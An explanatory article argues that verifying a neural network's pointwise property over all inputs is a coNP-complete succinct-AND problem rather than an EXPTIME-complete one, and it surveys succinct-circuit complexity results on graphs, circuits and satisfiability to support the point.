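# Checking a neural network on every input: what succinct-circuit complexity results do and do not show

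## What does it mean to check a network on every input, and why might it seem exponentially hard?

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody has tried. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require as they grow. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that many easy questions about graphs become exponentially hard when a small logic circuit describes the graph. A neural network looks much like such a circuit, which suggests an argument that checking a network on every input must take exponential time.

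### A network, a property and a counterexample

For verification, a neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with the tiny network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which doubles its input, adds 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. The last operation is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a ReLU network combines many weighted sums with many ReLUs. An image classifier is a larger function of the same kind. It takes pixel values and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Evaluating a network on one input is called a forward pass, and it takes little computation because each weight is used in only a few arithmetic operations.

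Proving that such a function is fully correct is usually out of reach because, as Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly. Narrower properties are easier to define. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. In a typical case from *FAME* (2026), every pixel in a picture of a handwritten 7 may vary slightly, and the score for "7" must stay above all the other scores for every picture within that range. Other properties depend on the network's job. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding another aircraft, using five measurements such as distance and angle. One of its properties, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when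 the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

All of these have the same form, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives the standard definition. Given a network F, a set X of allowed inputs and a property P, verification is the problem of deciding whether P(F, z) holds for all z in X. An input in X for which P fails is a counterexample. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, in practice a verification program, or verifier, searches for a counterexample. Finding one shows that the property is false, and proving that none exists shows that it is true.

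Such a proof need not check the inputs one at a time. For example, we can prove that the output of Albarghouthi's one-line network lies between 1 and 3 for every x between 0 and 1, even though there are infinitely many such x. Over that range, 2x + 1 runs from 1 to 3, and the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The number of inputs determines only how long it would take to try them all, and a faster method may or may not exist.

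### Why a sample is not enough, and how many inputs there are

A test establishes what happens on one input. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2014) reproduce Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. The article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds an exception. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, trying every one of them does prove it correct. A network on a digital computer always meets this condition, because its inputs are strings of finitely many bits. Exhaustive testing would therefore prove the network correct, if there were enough time and computing power to finish it.

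The full list of a function's outputs, one for each possible input, is its truth table. A function of n bits has a table of 2^n entries, so each extra bit doubles the table. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) describes a tool that writes out such tables for the single neurons of a trained network. A neuron with 6 input bits has 64 entries and one with 20 bits has 1,048,576, which is still manageable. For a whole network the numbers soon stop being manageable, even on a machine that could check a billion inputs a second:

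| Input bits | Possible inputs | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | about 10^12 | about 18 minutes |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585 years |
| 784 | about 10^236 | about 3 × 10^219 years |

The last row is for a 28 by 28 image, tiny by modern standards, in which every pixel is either black or white. Faster hardware barely helps, since a machine a million times faster can handle inputs only about 20 bits longer in the same time. The table can be huge even when a network takes only a few numbers as input. If each of the five aircraft measurements is a 32-bit number, the network has 160 input bits and about 10^48 possible inputs.

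Sampling gives some information. If a million randomly chosen black-and-white images all pass, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 images in a million fail. But with 10^236 possible images, that would still allow almost 3 × 10^230 failures. Failures can also be far rarer. If a network with 64 input bits misbehaves on exactly one input, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it.

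### The classes of problems

Calling a problem "exponentially hard" means claiming that every possible method of solving it is slow, not just trying everything. Complexity theory has terms for this kind of claim.

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions. They measure running time against n, the written length of the question, and take the worst case among all questions of that length. A polynomial running time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3. An exponential one grows like 2^n, or like 2 raised to some power of n. At n = 100, n^3 is a million steps and 2^n is about 10^30. In verification, the question consists of the network's description and the property to be checked. It does not list the images the network might process, so a short question can concern 10^236 images.

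P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In *Complexity Theory*, Allender, Loui and Regan (2012) give sorting and finding shortest paths as examples, and note that P has come to stand for the problems that are feasible to solve in practice.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Given the 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Another NP problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

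coNP is the mirror image, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The standard example is the question whether a formula is a tautology, that is, true under every setting of its variables. One setting that makes it false is a short proof of "no". A "yes" seems harder to prove. Allender and colleagues remark that the only obvious general way to prove a tautology in m variables is to go through all 2^m rows of its truth table, and that most complexity theorists believe no general method gets this down to polynomial time.

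PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of its hardest problems resemble deciding whether a player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. The player must have a first move such that, for every reply, they have another move, and so on until they win.

EXPTIME, also written EXP, is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. One of its hardest problems is deciding who wins from a given position in chess generalised to boards of any size. NEXP relates to EXPTIME as NP relates to P. In a guest article for Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 71* (2011), Ryan Williams informally describes NEXP as the class of problems with exponentially long solutions that a computer can verify in exponential time.

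The classes nest:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ NEXP

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. coNP, like NP, contains P and lies inside PSPACE. NP lies inside PSPACE because a computer can try every candidate proof one after another, reusing the same memory each time. Every problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time, because a computer with a polynomial amount of memory has at most exponentially many states and would loop forever if it repeated one.

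Proving that two classes differ is much harder. The time hierarchy theorem shows that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. It separates P from EXPTIME, and a version of it separates NP from NEXP. So at least one class in the chain from P to EXPTIME differs from the next, but nobody has proved which. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

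### Reductions and completeness

Membership in a complexity class only sets an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. For example, sorting a list is in EXPTIME, because any problem solvable in polynomial time is also solvable in exponential time. To show that a problem is hard, theorists use reductions.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick, mechanical translation that turns every question of type A into a question of type B with the same answer. Anyone who can solve B quickly can therefore solve A quickly, so B is at least as hard as A. Allender and colleagues give a short example. We can find out whether a network of people contains k mutual strangers by turning every pair of friends into strangers and every pair of strangers into friends, then asking whether the new network contains k mutual friends. Translating A into B does not show that A is hard, since an easy question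 can also be translated into a hard one.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and the tautology problem is coNP-complete. For P, theorists require the reduction to use very little memory, because otherwise nearly every problem in P would count as complete.

An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time method, because such a method would give one for every problem in EXPTIME, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. No such proof is known for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, because whether P equals NP is still an open question.

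### The same number written two ways

Running time is measured against the length of the question, so writing the same question differently can move it to another complexity class. For example, the number 13 takes thirteen marks in unary (1111111111111) but four digits in binary (1101). The gap widens quickly as numbers grow, and a million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary.

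The obvious way to decide whether a given program stops within T steps is to run it for T steps. If T is written in unary, the input is at least T symbols long, so this takes time proportional to the input's length, and the problem is P-complete. If T is written in binary, 20 digits can specify a million steps and 64 digits can specify more than 10^19. This shorter way of writing T is the only change, but it makes the problem EXPTIME-complete.

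### The argument

A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes in bits and outputs one bit. A small circuit can represent a much longer truth table, which lists its output on every input, much as binary shortens a number. Williams starts from any problem about long strings of bits and defines its succinct version, which asks the same question but takes as input a small circuit whose truth table is the long string. For example, if the string records which pairs of points in a graph have a line between them, the circuit describes the graph. The argument below uses a neural network in place of the circuit.

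1. A neural network is a small description of a huge object, the table of its outputs on all possible inputs.
2. Problems about objects described in this compressed way are EXPTIME-complete.
3. Therefore verifying a network over all its inputs takes exponential time.

Textbooks usually state the second premise as follows. If a problem needs polynomial time, then exponentially compressing its description gives a problem that needs exponential time. Suppose a method takes N^3 steps on a table with N entries. If a circuit with n input bits describes the table, then N is 2^n, and writing the table out and running the method takes about 2^(3n) steps. Kabanets (2017) gives a precise example in the lecture notes *CMPT 407*. Computing a circuit's output on a given input is P-complete, and the same problem is EXPTIME-complete when a small circuit describes the large circuit to be evaluated.

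Premise 1 looks correct when we compare sizes. A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights and other adjustable numbers, while the table of its outputs has about 10^236 entries. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, make the same comparison with matrices. They use a ReLU network with 2d input bits to represent a matrix with 2^d rows and 2^d columns. The network computes any entry from its row and column numbers in binary. With d = 20, a network with 40 inputs represents a matrix of about a trillion entries. We still need to examine what kind of object a real model's weights compress, because a table of outputs is different from a much larger network.

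Premise 2 cannot hold for every question about a compressed object, because looking up one entry of the table takes only one forward pass. *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) makes the more careful claim that the complexity is "often" exponentially higher. The arithmetic above does not prove the premise either, since it gives the running time of one method and a faster one might exist. Kabanets also notes that very few of the exponentially large circuits have a short description, so the compressible cases might be the easy ones. A proof has to rule that out for each problem separately.

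The remaining step, to the conclusion, depends on the unstated assumption that the EXPTIME theorems apply to the question "does every entry of this table pass?" Even if they do, completeness concerns the worst case over all networks of a given size, and someone checking a single trained network would still need a reason to think that theirs is one of the hard ones.

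## What do the succinct-circuit theorems prove?

The premise that compressed problems are EXPTIME-complete comes from theorems about graphs and circuits, most of them from the 1980s. These theorems put different compressed problems in different classes. Deciding whether a compressed graph has an edge is NP-complete, deciding whether it is connected is PSPACE-complete, and evaluating a compressed circuit is EXPTIME-complete. All three problems are easy when the graph or circuit is written out in full.

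### A graph written as a circuit

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A computer can store it as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per vertex and a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge. A succinct circuit replaces this table. Each of 2^b vertices gets a b-bit label, and the circuit C(u, v) takes 2b input bits and outputs 1 exactly when an edge joins u and v. If the number of vertices is not a power of two, the circuit outputs 0 for the unused labels, as in the definition in *The Complexity of Homomorphism Reconstruction Revisited* (2026).

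In a hypercube, for example, two vertices share an edge when their b-bit labels differ in exactly one bit. For b = 3, the graph is an ordinary cube with 8 vertices and 12 edges, and 000 has the neighbours 001, 010 and 100. The circuit compares the two labels bit by bit and checks that exactly one bit differs. For each bit, the comparison takes 4 gates, and tracking whether there has been one difference or more takes another 3, so the circuit needs about 7b gates.

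At b = 3 the circuit saves little space, because the matrix has only 64 entries. At b = 100 the circuit has about 700 gates, while the graph has about 1.3 × 10^30 vertices, 6.3 × 10^31 edges and a matrix of about 1.6 × 10^60 entries. Most graphs follow no such rule, and their smallest circuits are not much smaller than their matrices.

Galperin and Wigderson (1983), in *Succinct representations of graphs*, were the first to study how hard graph problems become when the graph is given as a small circuit. A graph regular enough to have a small circuit is not, in general, easier to analyse, although that was the hope, according to Das, Scharpfenecker and Torán (2015) in *Succinct Encodings of Graph Isomorphism*.

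Here, "harder" means harder relative to a shorter input, as with a time limit written in binary. Gupta, Huang and colleagues point out in *The Computational Complexity of Factored Graphs* that the problem itself has not necessarily become harder.

### Finding a single edge

Given a graph's adjacency matrix, we can check whether the graph has any edges by scanning for a 1. Galperin and Wigderson proved that the succinct version of this problem is NP-hard. A proof similar to the one in *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* starts from any logical formula F with n variables and builds a graph whose vertices have labels of n + 1 bits. The only edges join the all-zeros vertex to each vertex 1w for which the setting w makes F true.

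A small circuit describes this graph. It checks that one label is all zeros and that the other starts with 1, then evaluates F on the remaining bits. The graph has an edge exactly when F is satisfiable, so a fast method for deciding whether a graph described by a circuit has an edge would also solve satisfiability. The edge problem is also in NP, because the labels u and v of two vertices joined by an edge are a short proof of "yes", and running the circuit C once on them confirms the edge. The problem is therefore NP-complete, as is succinct OR, the closely related problem of deciding whether a circuit's truth table contains a 1.

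The same construction works for triangles if it uses two hubs that are always joined by an edge. Each satisfying setting then gives a vertex with edges to both hubs, which completes a triangle.

Galperin and Wigderson gave a general condition under which the trick works. A small circuit must be able to describe a graph that lacks the property in question but gains it when any edges are added between one particular vertex, v, and the others. The reduction adds an edge from v to vertex w exactly when w satisfies F, so the resulting graph has the property exactly when F is satisfiable. Connectivity meets this condition. If v is isolated and the other vertices form a star, adding any edge from v to the star connects the graph.

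This argument shows that succinct connectivity is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It does not show that the problem is in NP, so the abstract of the *Survey* is too loose when it calls connectedness NP-complete. A proof that two vertices are connected may need a path with exponentially many steps. Balcázar, Lozano and Torán proved in 1992 that the problem is PSPACE-hard (reported in Gamard, Goubault-Larrecq and colleagues, *Hardness of Monadic Second-Order Formulae over Succinct Graphs*, 2023).

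Succinct connectivity is also no harder than PSPACE. To check whether a path of at most 2^k steps leads from u to v, a computer can try every possible midpoint and check each half, of at most 2^(k-1) steps, in the same way. It needs to store only one midpoint per level of recursion, and about b levels are enough. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, and it is NP-complete only if NP = PSPACE.

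### How a reduction carries over to compressed inputs

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1986) found a way to reuse the reductions that theorists already had for ordinary inputs, which is faster than constructing a new one by hand for every problem.

An ordinary polynomial-time reduction will not do, because it may read its whole input. If a circuit with n input bits describes that input, reading all of it takes 2^n steps. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis therefore required the reduction to be local. Given a position i, a program must be able to compute the i-th bit of the output in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input's length, looking up only the few input bits it needs. Their lifting lemma says that if problem A reduces to problem B in this way, then succinct A reduces to succinct B in polynomial time. The proof builds the new circuit directly:

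1. Start with a circuit C that has n input bits and s gates. Its truth table is a string x of length N = 2^n, and the reduction would turn x into another string f(x).
2. The length of f(x) is at most N^k for some fixed k. Writing down a position i in f(x) therefore takes about kn bits, and the new circuit has that many inputs.
3. The program that computes bit i of f(x) runs for at most (log N)^c steps for some fixed c. Since log N = n, this is n^c steps.
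4. Unroll those steps into gates, which increases the size only polynomially. Wherever the program looks up bit j of x, insert a copy of C and feed it j. Its output is the bit that the program wanted.
5. The result contains at most n^c copies of C plus a polynomial number of other gates, so we can build it in polynomial time. Its truth table is f(x), which is a "yes" case of B exactly when x is a "yes" case of A.

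The translation between mutual friends and mutual strangers is a very local reduction, because each entry of the new matrix is the opposite of one entry of the old one. The new circuit is therefore C with a NOT gate at the end, plus a check that u and v are different people.

The *Survey* works through a slightly harder case, the reduction from 3SAT to independent set. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (a variable or its negation), and at least one literal in every clause must be true. The independent set problem is to find k vertices with no edges among them. The reduction makes one vertex for each literal in each clause and joins two vertices if they are in the same clause or contradict each other, as x and not-x do. An independent set with as many vertices as there are clauses therefore contains one literal from every clause, with no contradictions, and making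 those literals true satisfies the formula. A program can decide whether two vertices share an edge by looking up only two literals, however long the formula is.

The lemma moves hardness from one compressed problem to another, so we first need a compressed problem that we know is hard. We can build one by padding. We start with any problem that a computer can solve in 2^p steps, where p is a polynomial in the length of the input, and append 2^p blanks to each input. The same computation takes polynomial time in the length of the padded input, so the padded problem is in P. A small circuit can still describe the padded input, because it only has to store the original bits and output "blank" everywhere else. The succinct version of the padded problem is therefore as hard as the original exponential-time problem. If the padded problem has a local reduction to circuit value (the problem of computing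 a circuit's output), then succinct circuit value is EXPTIME-hard by the lemma.

### Why a small circuit can describe an exponentially long computation

The local reduction exists because computation is repetitive. Theorists usually show this on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time and moves by at most one cell per step. If we write down the whole tape after every step, one row below another, we get a grid called a computation table or tableau. The following machine flips bits from left to right:

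| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (head) | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (head) | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 (head) | blank |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | blank (head) |

Each cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the head was on the cell above, we flip the bit. If the head was one place to the left, we copy the bit and put the head here. Otherwise we only copy the bit. Haase (2014) explains in *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* how this turns any computation into a circuit. The machine's rules determine one small block of gates that computes a cell from the three above it, and the circuit has a copy of that block at every position in the grid.

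A circuit that simulates a computation of T steps needs about T^2 blocks. When T is polynomial, we can write the circuit out, which is why circuit value is P-complete. When T is 2^100, the circuit is too large to write out, but we can still describe it with a second, small circuit D. *Quantum interactive proofs with weak error bounds* (2010) defines D as a circuit that takes a gate's number and returns the gate's kind and the numbers of the gates that feed into it.

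Here a gate's number consists of its step, its cell and its place within the block. Its kind depends only on its place in the block, because all the blocks are alike. Its inputs come from the same block or from the row above, at most one cell to the left or right, so D does little more than add or subtract 1, which takes a few hundred gates for 100-bit numbers. For the top row, D returns the bits of the machine's input, which are built into D, followed by blanks. *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022) uses the same method and calls the underlying reduction "highly repetitive".

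Succinct circuit value is the problem of computing the large circuit's output, given only D. The tableau shows that every problem in EXPTIME reduces to it. The problem is also in EXPTIME, because a computer can evaluate the exponentially many gates one at a time and store the results. Succinct circuit value is therefore EXPTIME-complete.

One run of D gives a gate's wiring but not its output. To find the output, we may have to work through all the earlier rows, and there can be exponentially many of them. In the edge problem, one run of C determines whether two vertices share an edge, without checking any other pair. Both problems have an exponentially large object described by a small circuit, so those two features alone don't make a problem EXPTIME-hard.

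### From satisfiability to NEXP

The same grid works for nondeterministic machines, which may have several permitted moves at a step and answer "yes" if some sequence of choices leads to "yes". Different choices can fill the grid differently, so the reduction uses variables for the contents of each cell. Clauses require the top row to hold the input, each cell to fit the three above it, and the machine to end in "yes". The resulting 3SAT formula is satisfiable exactly when there is a valid way to fill the grid.

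This formula is exponentially long for a NEXP machine, but the clauses for one cell look like the clauses for any other with the variable numbers shifted, so a small circuit can list them. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) defines an instance of Succinct 3SAT by two numbers, n and m, and a circuit. The formula has 2^n variables and 2^m clauses, and the circuit takes a clause number and a position from 1 to 3 and returns the literal at that position. Succinct 3SAT is NEXP-complete. It lies in NEXP because a guessing machine can write out the formula, guess a value for every variable and check all the clauses in exponential time.

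The lifting lemma then extends the result from 3SAT to independent set, and from there to clique, the problem of finding k vertices that are all connected to each other. More generally, Williams (2011) states in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* that the succinct version of every known NP-complete problem is NEXP-complete.

Succinct encoding has the same effect on problems in larger classes. A quantified Boolean formula has "for every" and "there exists" in front of its variables, and deciding whether it is true is PSPACE-complete. Bläser and Czerner show that the succinct version of this problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. They use this result to prove EXPSPACE-completeness for a form of the board game Go in which no position may repeat and a circuit describes the past positions. Natarajan and Wright (2019), in *NEEXP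 ⊆ MIP*, work with Succinct-Succinct-3Sat, in which the formula is compressed twice. This problem is complete for nondeterministic doubly exponential time.

| Problem | Written out in full | Given as a succinct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the graph have an edge? | in P | NP-complete |
| Is the graph connected? | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| What does this circuit output? | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
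| 3SAT, independent set, clique | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Is this quantified formula true? | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

The first three problems can all be solved in polynomial time when the input is written out, but their succinct versions are in three different classes. Galperin and Wigderson had already noticed that problems equally hard on ordinary graphs may differ in difficulty on succinct ones. If a problem is in P, that guarantees only that its succinct version is in EXPTIME.

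### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

For succinct 3SAT, Williams gives a precise limit on how fast any method can be. It depends on the time hierarchy theorem.

The proof of that theorem builds a program that disagrees with every fast program. Given the text of any program P, the new program runs P on P's own text for up to t steps and then gives the opposite answer. If P finishes within t steps, the two programs disagree on that input, so no program that always finishes within t steps can solve the same problem as the new one. The new program needs only somewhat more than t steps, mostly for the simulation. A similar theorem holds for machines that guess, but its proof needs more care because such a machine answers "no" only when every sequence of guesses fails, which makes a "no" hard to reverse. In particular, a guessing machine can solve some problems in 2^n steps that no guessing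 machine can solve in substantially fewer.

Williams combines this with an economical version of the tableau reduction. For any problem that a guessing machine can solve in 2^n steps, this reduction turns an input of length n into a succinct 3SAT circuit with at most n + 4 log n input bits and polynomially many gates. Suppose an algorithm could solve succinct 3SAT on circuits with m inputs in 2^(m - g(m)) steps, where g grows faster than any multiple of log m. Combined with the reduction, it would solve the original problem in about 2^(n + 4 log n - g(n)) steps. Because 2^g(n) grows faster than any polynomial in n, this total would be far below 2^n even after adding the reduction's polynomial overhead. The hierarchy theorem rules out such a speedup for every problem solvable in 2^n steps.

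No algorithm solves succinct 3SAT in time 2^(n - ω(log n)), where ω(log n) is any function that grows faster than every multiple of log n. This rules out running times such as 2^(0.99n) and 2^(n - √n), but not 2^n / n^100, which lowers the exponent by only 100 log n. The bound also holds for nondeterministic algorithms, which can guess a solution and check it. It is nearly optimal for them, because guessing and checking takes 2^n steps times a polynomial in the size of the circuit.

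The strength of the lower bound depends on how few input bits the reduction uses. The simple grid has a row for every step and a column for every cell, so its circuit needs a multiple of n input bits. With 3n inputs, for instance, the same argument would rule out only methods faster than about 2^(m/3) on circuits with m inputs, which is still an exponential bound but a much weaker one.

Nothing in this argument assumes that P differs from NP, whereas the edge problem is hard only if the two do differ.

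### Encodings that leave problems easier

All of these results allow arbitrary circuits. Das and colleagues asked what happens if the description must be a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs, or in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of ORs. The two look like mirror images, but they give very different results:

| Problem | Written out in full | DNF description | CNF description |
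|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a directed path from s to t? | NL-complete | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is this CNF formula satisfiable? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Longest induced path | NP-complete | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Dominating set | NP-complete | PP-complete | NEXP-complete |

NL is the class of problems that a guessing machine can solve with only logarithmic memory, and it lies inside P. PP includes problems of deciding whether at least a given number of candidates pass a quick test, for example whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least k inputs. PP contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

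The difference arises because each AND term in a DNF formula can express only a simple pattern. For example, the term "u starts with 1 and v starts with 0" joins every vertex whose label starts with 1 to every vertex whose label starts with 0. With 3-bit labels, this joins 4 vertices to 4 others, creating 16 edges. A formula with m terms therefore describes a graph made of m such sets of edges, however many vertices the graph has.

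We can find a path through this graph by moving from bundle to bundle. One bundle leads to another if some label fits both the end pattern of the first and the start pattern of the second, which is easy to check by comparing the two patterns. The search runs over m bundles instead of 2^b vertices, so compression does not make finding a path harder.

The dominating set problem is to find at most k vertices such that every other vertex shares an edge with one of them. In a DNF graph, at most 2m vertices, one from each side of every bundle, are enough to cover all the vertices that have edges. The set must also include every vertex without edges. There can be exponentially many of these, so the hard part is counting them, which raises the problem's complexity to PP. The problem is NEXP-complete when the graph is given by a general circuit or a CNF formula.

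DNF formulas achieve this partly because they cannot describe some very regular graphs concisely. In a hypercube, a term that left any bit of u free would join v to two neighbouring vertices, forming a triangle, but a hypercube has no triangles. The same holds for the bits of v, so each term must fix every bit of both labels and therefore describes a single edge. For b = 100, a circuit for the hypercube needs 700 gates, while a DNF formula needs more than 6 × 10^31 terms.

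Gupta and colleagues studied another restricted encoding, which builds large graphs as products and unions of k small ones with at most n vertices each. The hypercube fits this encoding because it is a product of b copies of a single edge. Here too, the outcome depends on the question. They can count cliques of a fixed size s in time proportional to n^s times a factor that depends on s and k, so adding more small graphs does not raise the exponent of n. For the problem of building an independent set by a particular step-by-step method, they prove without relying on any conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to k.

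### How general is the hardness?

Galperin and Wigderson could not find a "nontrivial" property that was solvable in polynomial time on succinct graphs. They conjectured that all nontrivial properties are NP-hard on such graphs, but did not settle on a definition of "nontrivial". Gamard and colleagues proved a version of this conjecture for the wide class of properties expressible in monadic second-order logic. Sentences in this logic can use "there is" and "for all" with both vertices and sets of vertices. They can express, for example, that a graph is connected or that no vertex has two outgoing edges.

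Their theorem's only condition is that, for some fixed limit on clique-width, infinitely many graphs within that limit have the property and infinitely many lack it. Clique-width is the number of colours needed to build a graph by merging smaller pieces, when each merge may add edges only according to the vertices' colours. Paths and trees need few colours, while large square grids need many. Whenever the condition holds, testing the property on succinct graphs is NP-hard or coNP-hard. By contrast, an earlier theorem by Courcelle shows that every property of this kind can be tested in linear time on explicitly given graphs of limited clique-width.

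The proof resembles the hub construction. The circuit reads part of each vertex's label as a setting of the variables in a formula F. If the setting satisfies F, the vertices whose labels contain it form a separate copy of a special graph, which determines whether the whole graph has the property regardless of what else the graph contains. For connectivity, any separate piece works because it makes the whole graph disconnected. Settings that don't satisfy F add links to a long chain, which on its own gives the opposite answer. Whether the whole graph has the property therefore depends on whether F is satisfiable. The problem is NP-hard if the special graph makes the property true, and coNP-hard if it makes the property false.

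The theorem gives only a lower bound on difficulty. It covers both the edge question, which is no harder than NP, and connectivity, which is PSPACE-complete. It does not show that any property is EXPTIME-hard.

The condition cannot simply be dropped. Gamard and colleagues construct a property that infinitely many graphs have and infinitely many lack, but which is very probably neither NP-hard nor coNP-hard. The sizes of the graphs that have it are so rare and irregular that a reduction could hardly ever produce one of these graphs. A reduction from satisfiability would give a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability on infinitely many long ranges of formula sizes, which few theorists would expect. It is still not known whether the property itself can be tested in polynomial time on succinct graphs.

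## Which succinct problem is "check every input"?

Checking every input of a network means deciding whether every entry in a truth table is 1. This problem, succinct AND, is coNP-complete, and nobody has shown that it is EXPTIME-hard. The EXPTIME theorems are about other questions on the same kind of table.

### From a network and a property to one circuit

A network running on a digital computer is a Boolean circuit. Adding or multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes at most a few thousand gates, and so does computing max(0, x). For most properties that people verify, there is also a quick test of a single input and its output. We can attach this test to the network to get a checking circuit K. K outputs 1 on an input z if z is outside the allowed set or if the network's output on z passes the test, so it outputs 0 only on counterexamples.

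For the aircraft property described earlier, K takes the five measurements as 160 input bits. It outputs 0 exactly when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing but the network advises "clear of conflict". The network has the property if all of the roughly 10^48 entries in K's truth table are 1. A property is pointwise if it holds exactly when every input-output pair passes a quick test on its own. Verifying a pointwise property therefore means computing the AND of a truth table.

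The opposite problem, deciding whether a table contains a 1, is succinct OR, which Williams identifies with circuit satisfiability. Adding a NOT gate to K's output flips every entry in its table, so K's table is all 1s exactly when the new table contains no 1. Since succinct OR is NP-complete, succinct AND is coNP-complete.

Networks might still be an especially easy kind of circuit, but they are not. On bits, 1 - x computes NOT and max(0, x + y - 1) computes AND, so a ReLU network can imitate any circuit gate by gate at about the same size. Researchers have also proved the result for particular kinds of network. In a binarized network, each neuron outputs only +1 or -1, and *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether any input makes the network output +1 is NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity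 of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove the same for ReLU networks that use fixed-point or floating-point numbers, when linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and the outputs of interest. (Networks over the real numbers have infinitely many inputs and need a different proof.)

Both papers show membership in NP by guessing an input, running the network on it and checking the output. A "no" answer to a verification question therefore has a short proof. If a network that classifies 28 by 28 black-and-white images lacks a property, one 784-bit input and one forward pass are enough to show it, even though the table has about 10^236 entries.

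### One table, two questions

Succinct circuit value also starts from a small circuit with a huge truth table, but it is EXPTIME-complete. A circuit with three input bits can show the difference. Let C(a, b, c) output c, except that it flips c when a = 1 and b = 0. Its truth table has eight entries.

We can also read these eight bits as the description of a small circuit with four gates. Gate 0 always outputs 0 and gate 1 always outputs 1. Gates 2 and 3 are NAND gates, which output 0 only if both of their inputs are 1. The table records which gates feed into them, using two binary digits for each gate number:

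| Input abc | Output of C | Meaning as part of a circuit description |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | Gate 2, first input, first digit |
| 001 | 1 | Gate 2, first input, second digit |
| 010 | 0 | Gate 2, second input, first digit |
| 011 | 1 | Gate 2, second input, second digit |
| 100 | 1 | Gate 3, first input, first digit |
| 101 | 0 | Gate 3, first input, second digit |
| 110 | 0 | Gate 3, second input, first digit |
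| 111 | 1 | Gate 3, second input, second digit |

Suppose we first ask whether every entry is 1. The answer is no, because the entry for input 000 is not 1. We do not need to look at the other seven entries.

To find the output of gate 3, we first work out the output of gate 2. Both inputs of gate 2 come from gate 1 (01 in binary), so it receives two 1s and outputs 0. Gate 3 takes its inputs from gate 2 (10 in binary) and gate 1, so it receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1. No single entry of the table gives this answer. If we change the entry for 001 from 1 to 0, gate 2 receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1. Gate 3 then receives two 1s and outputs 0, although its own four entries have not changed.

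Either question is quick to answer for eight entries, but a circuit with 100 input bits could describe about 5 × 10^27 NAND gates in this way. A single 0 would still settle the AND question, whereas the output of the last gate could depend on a chain of calculations through all the others. Distant entries are also linked in Succinct 3SAT, because the same variable can appear in exponentially many clauses, and a value that satisfies one clause may violate another far away in the table.

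Succinct circuit value would be much easier if we had a small circuit V that computed the output of every gate. To check V, we would use C to find the two inputs of each NAND gate, then test whether V's value for the gate is the NAND of its values for those inputs. A single failure would prove V wrong, so checking V is a succinct AND problem. *Quantum interactive proofs with weak error bounds* uses the same kind of test, in which the gate values must satisfy exponentially many local constraints. The hard part of succinct circuit value is therefore finding the values, since we may not have a small V. In verification we already have the values, because a forward pass gives the network's output on any input.

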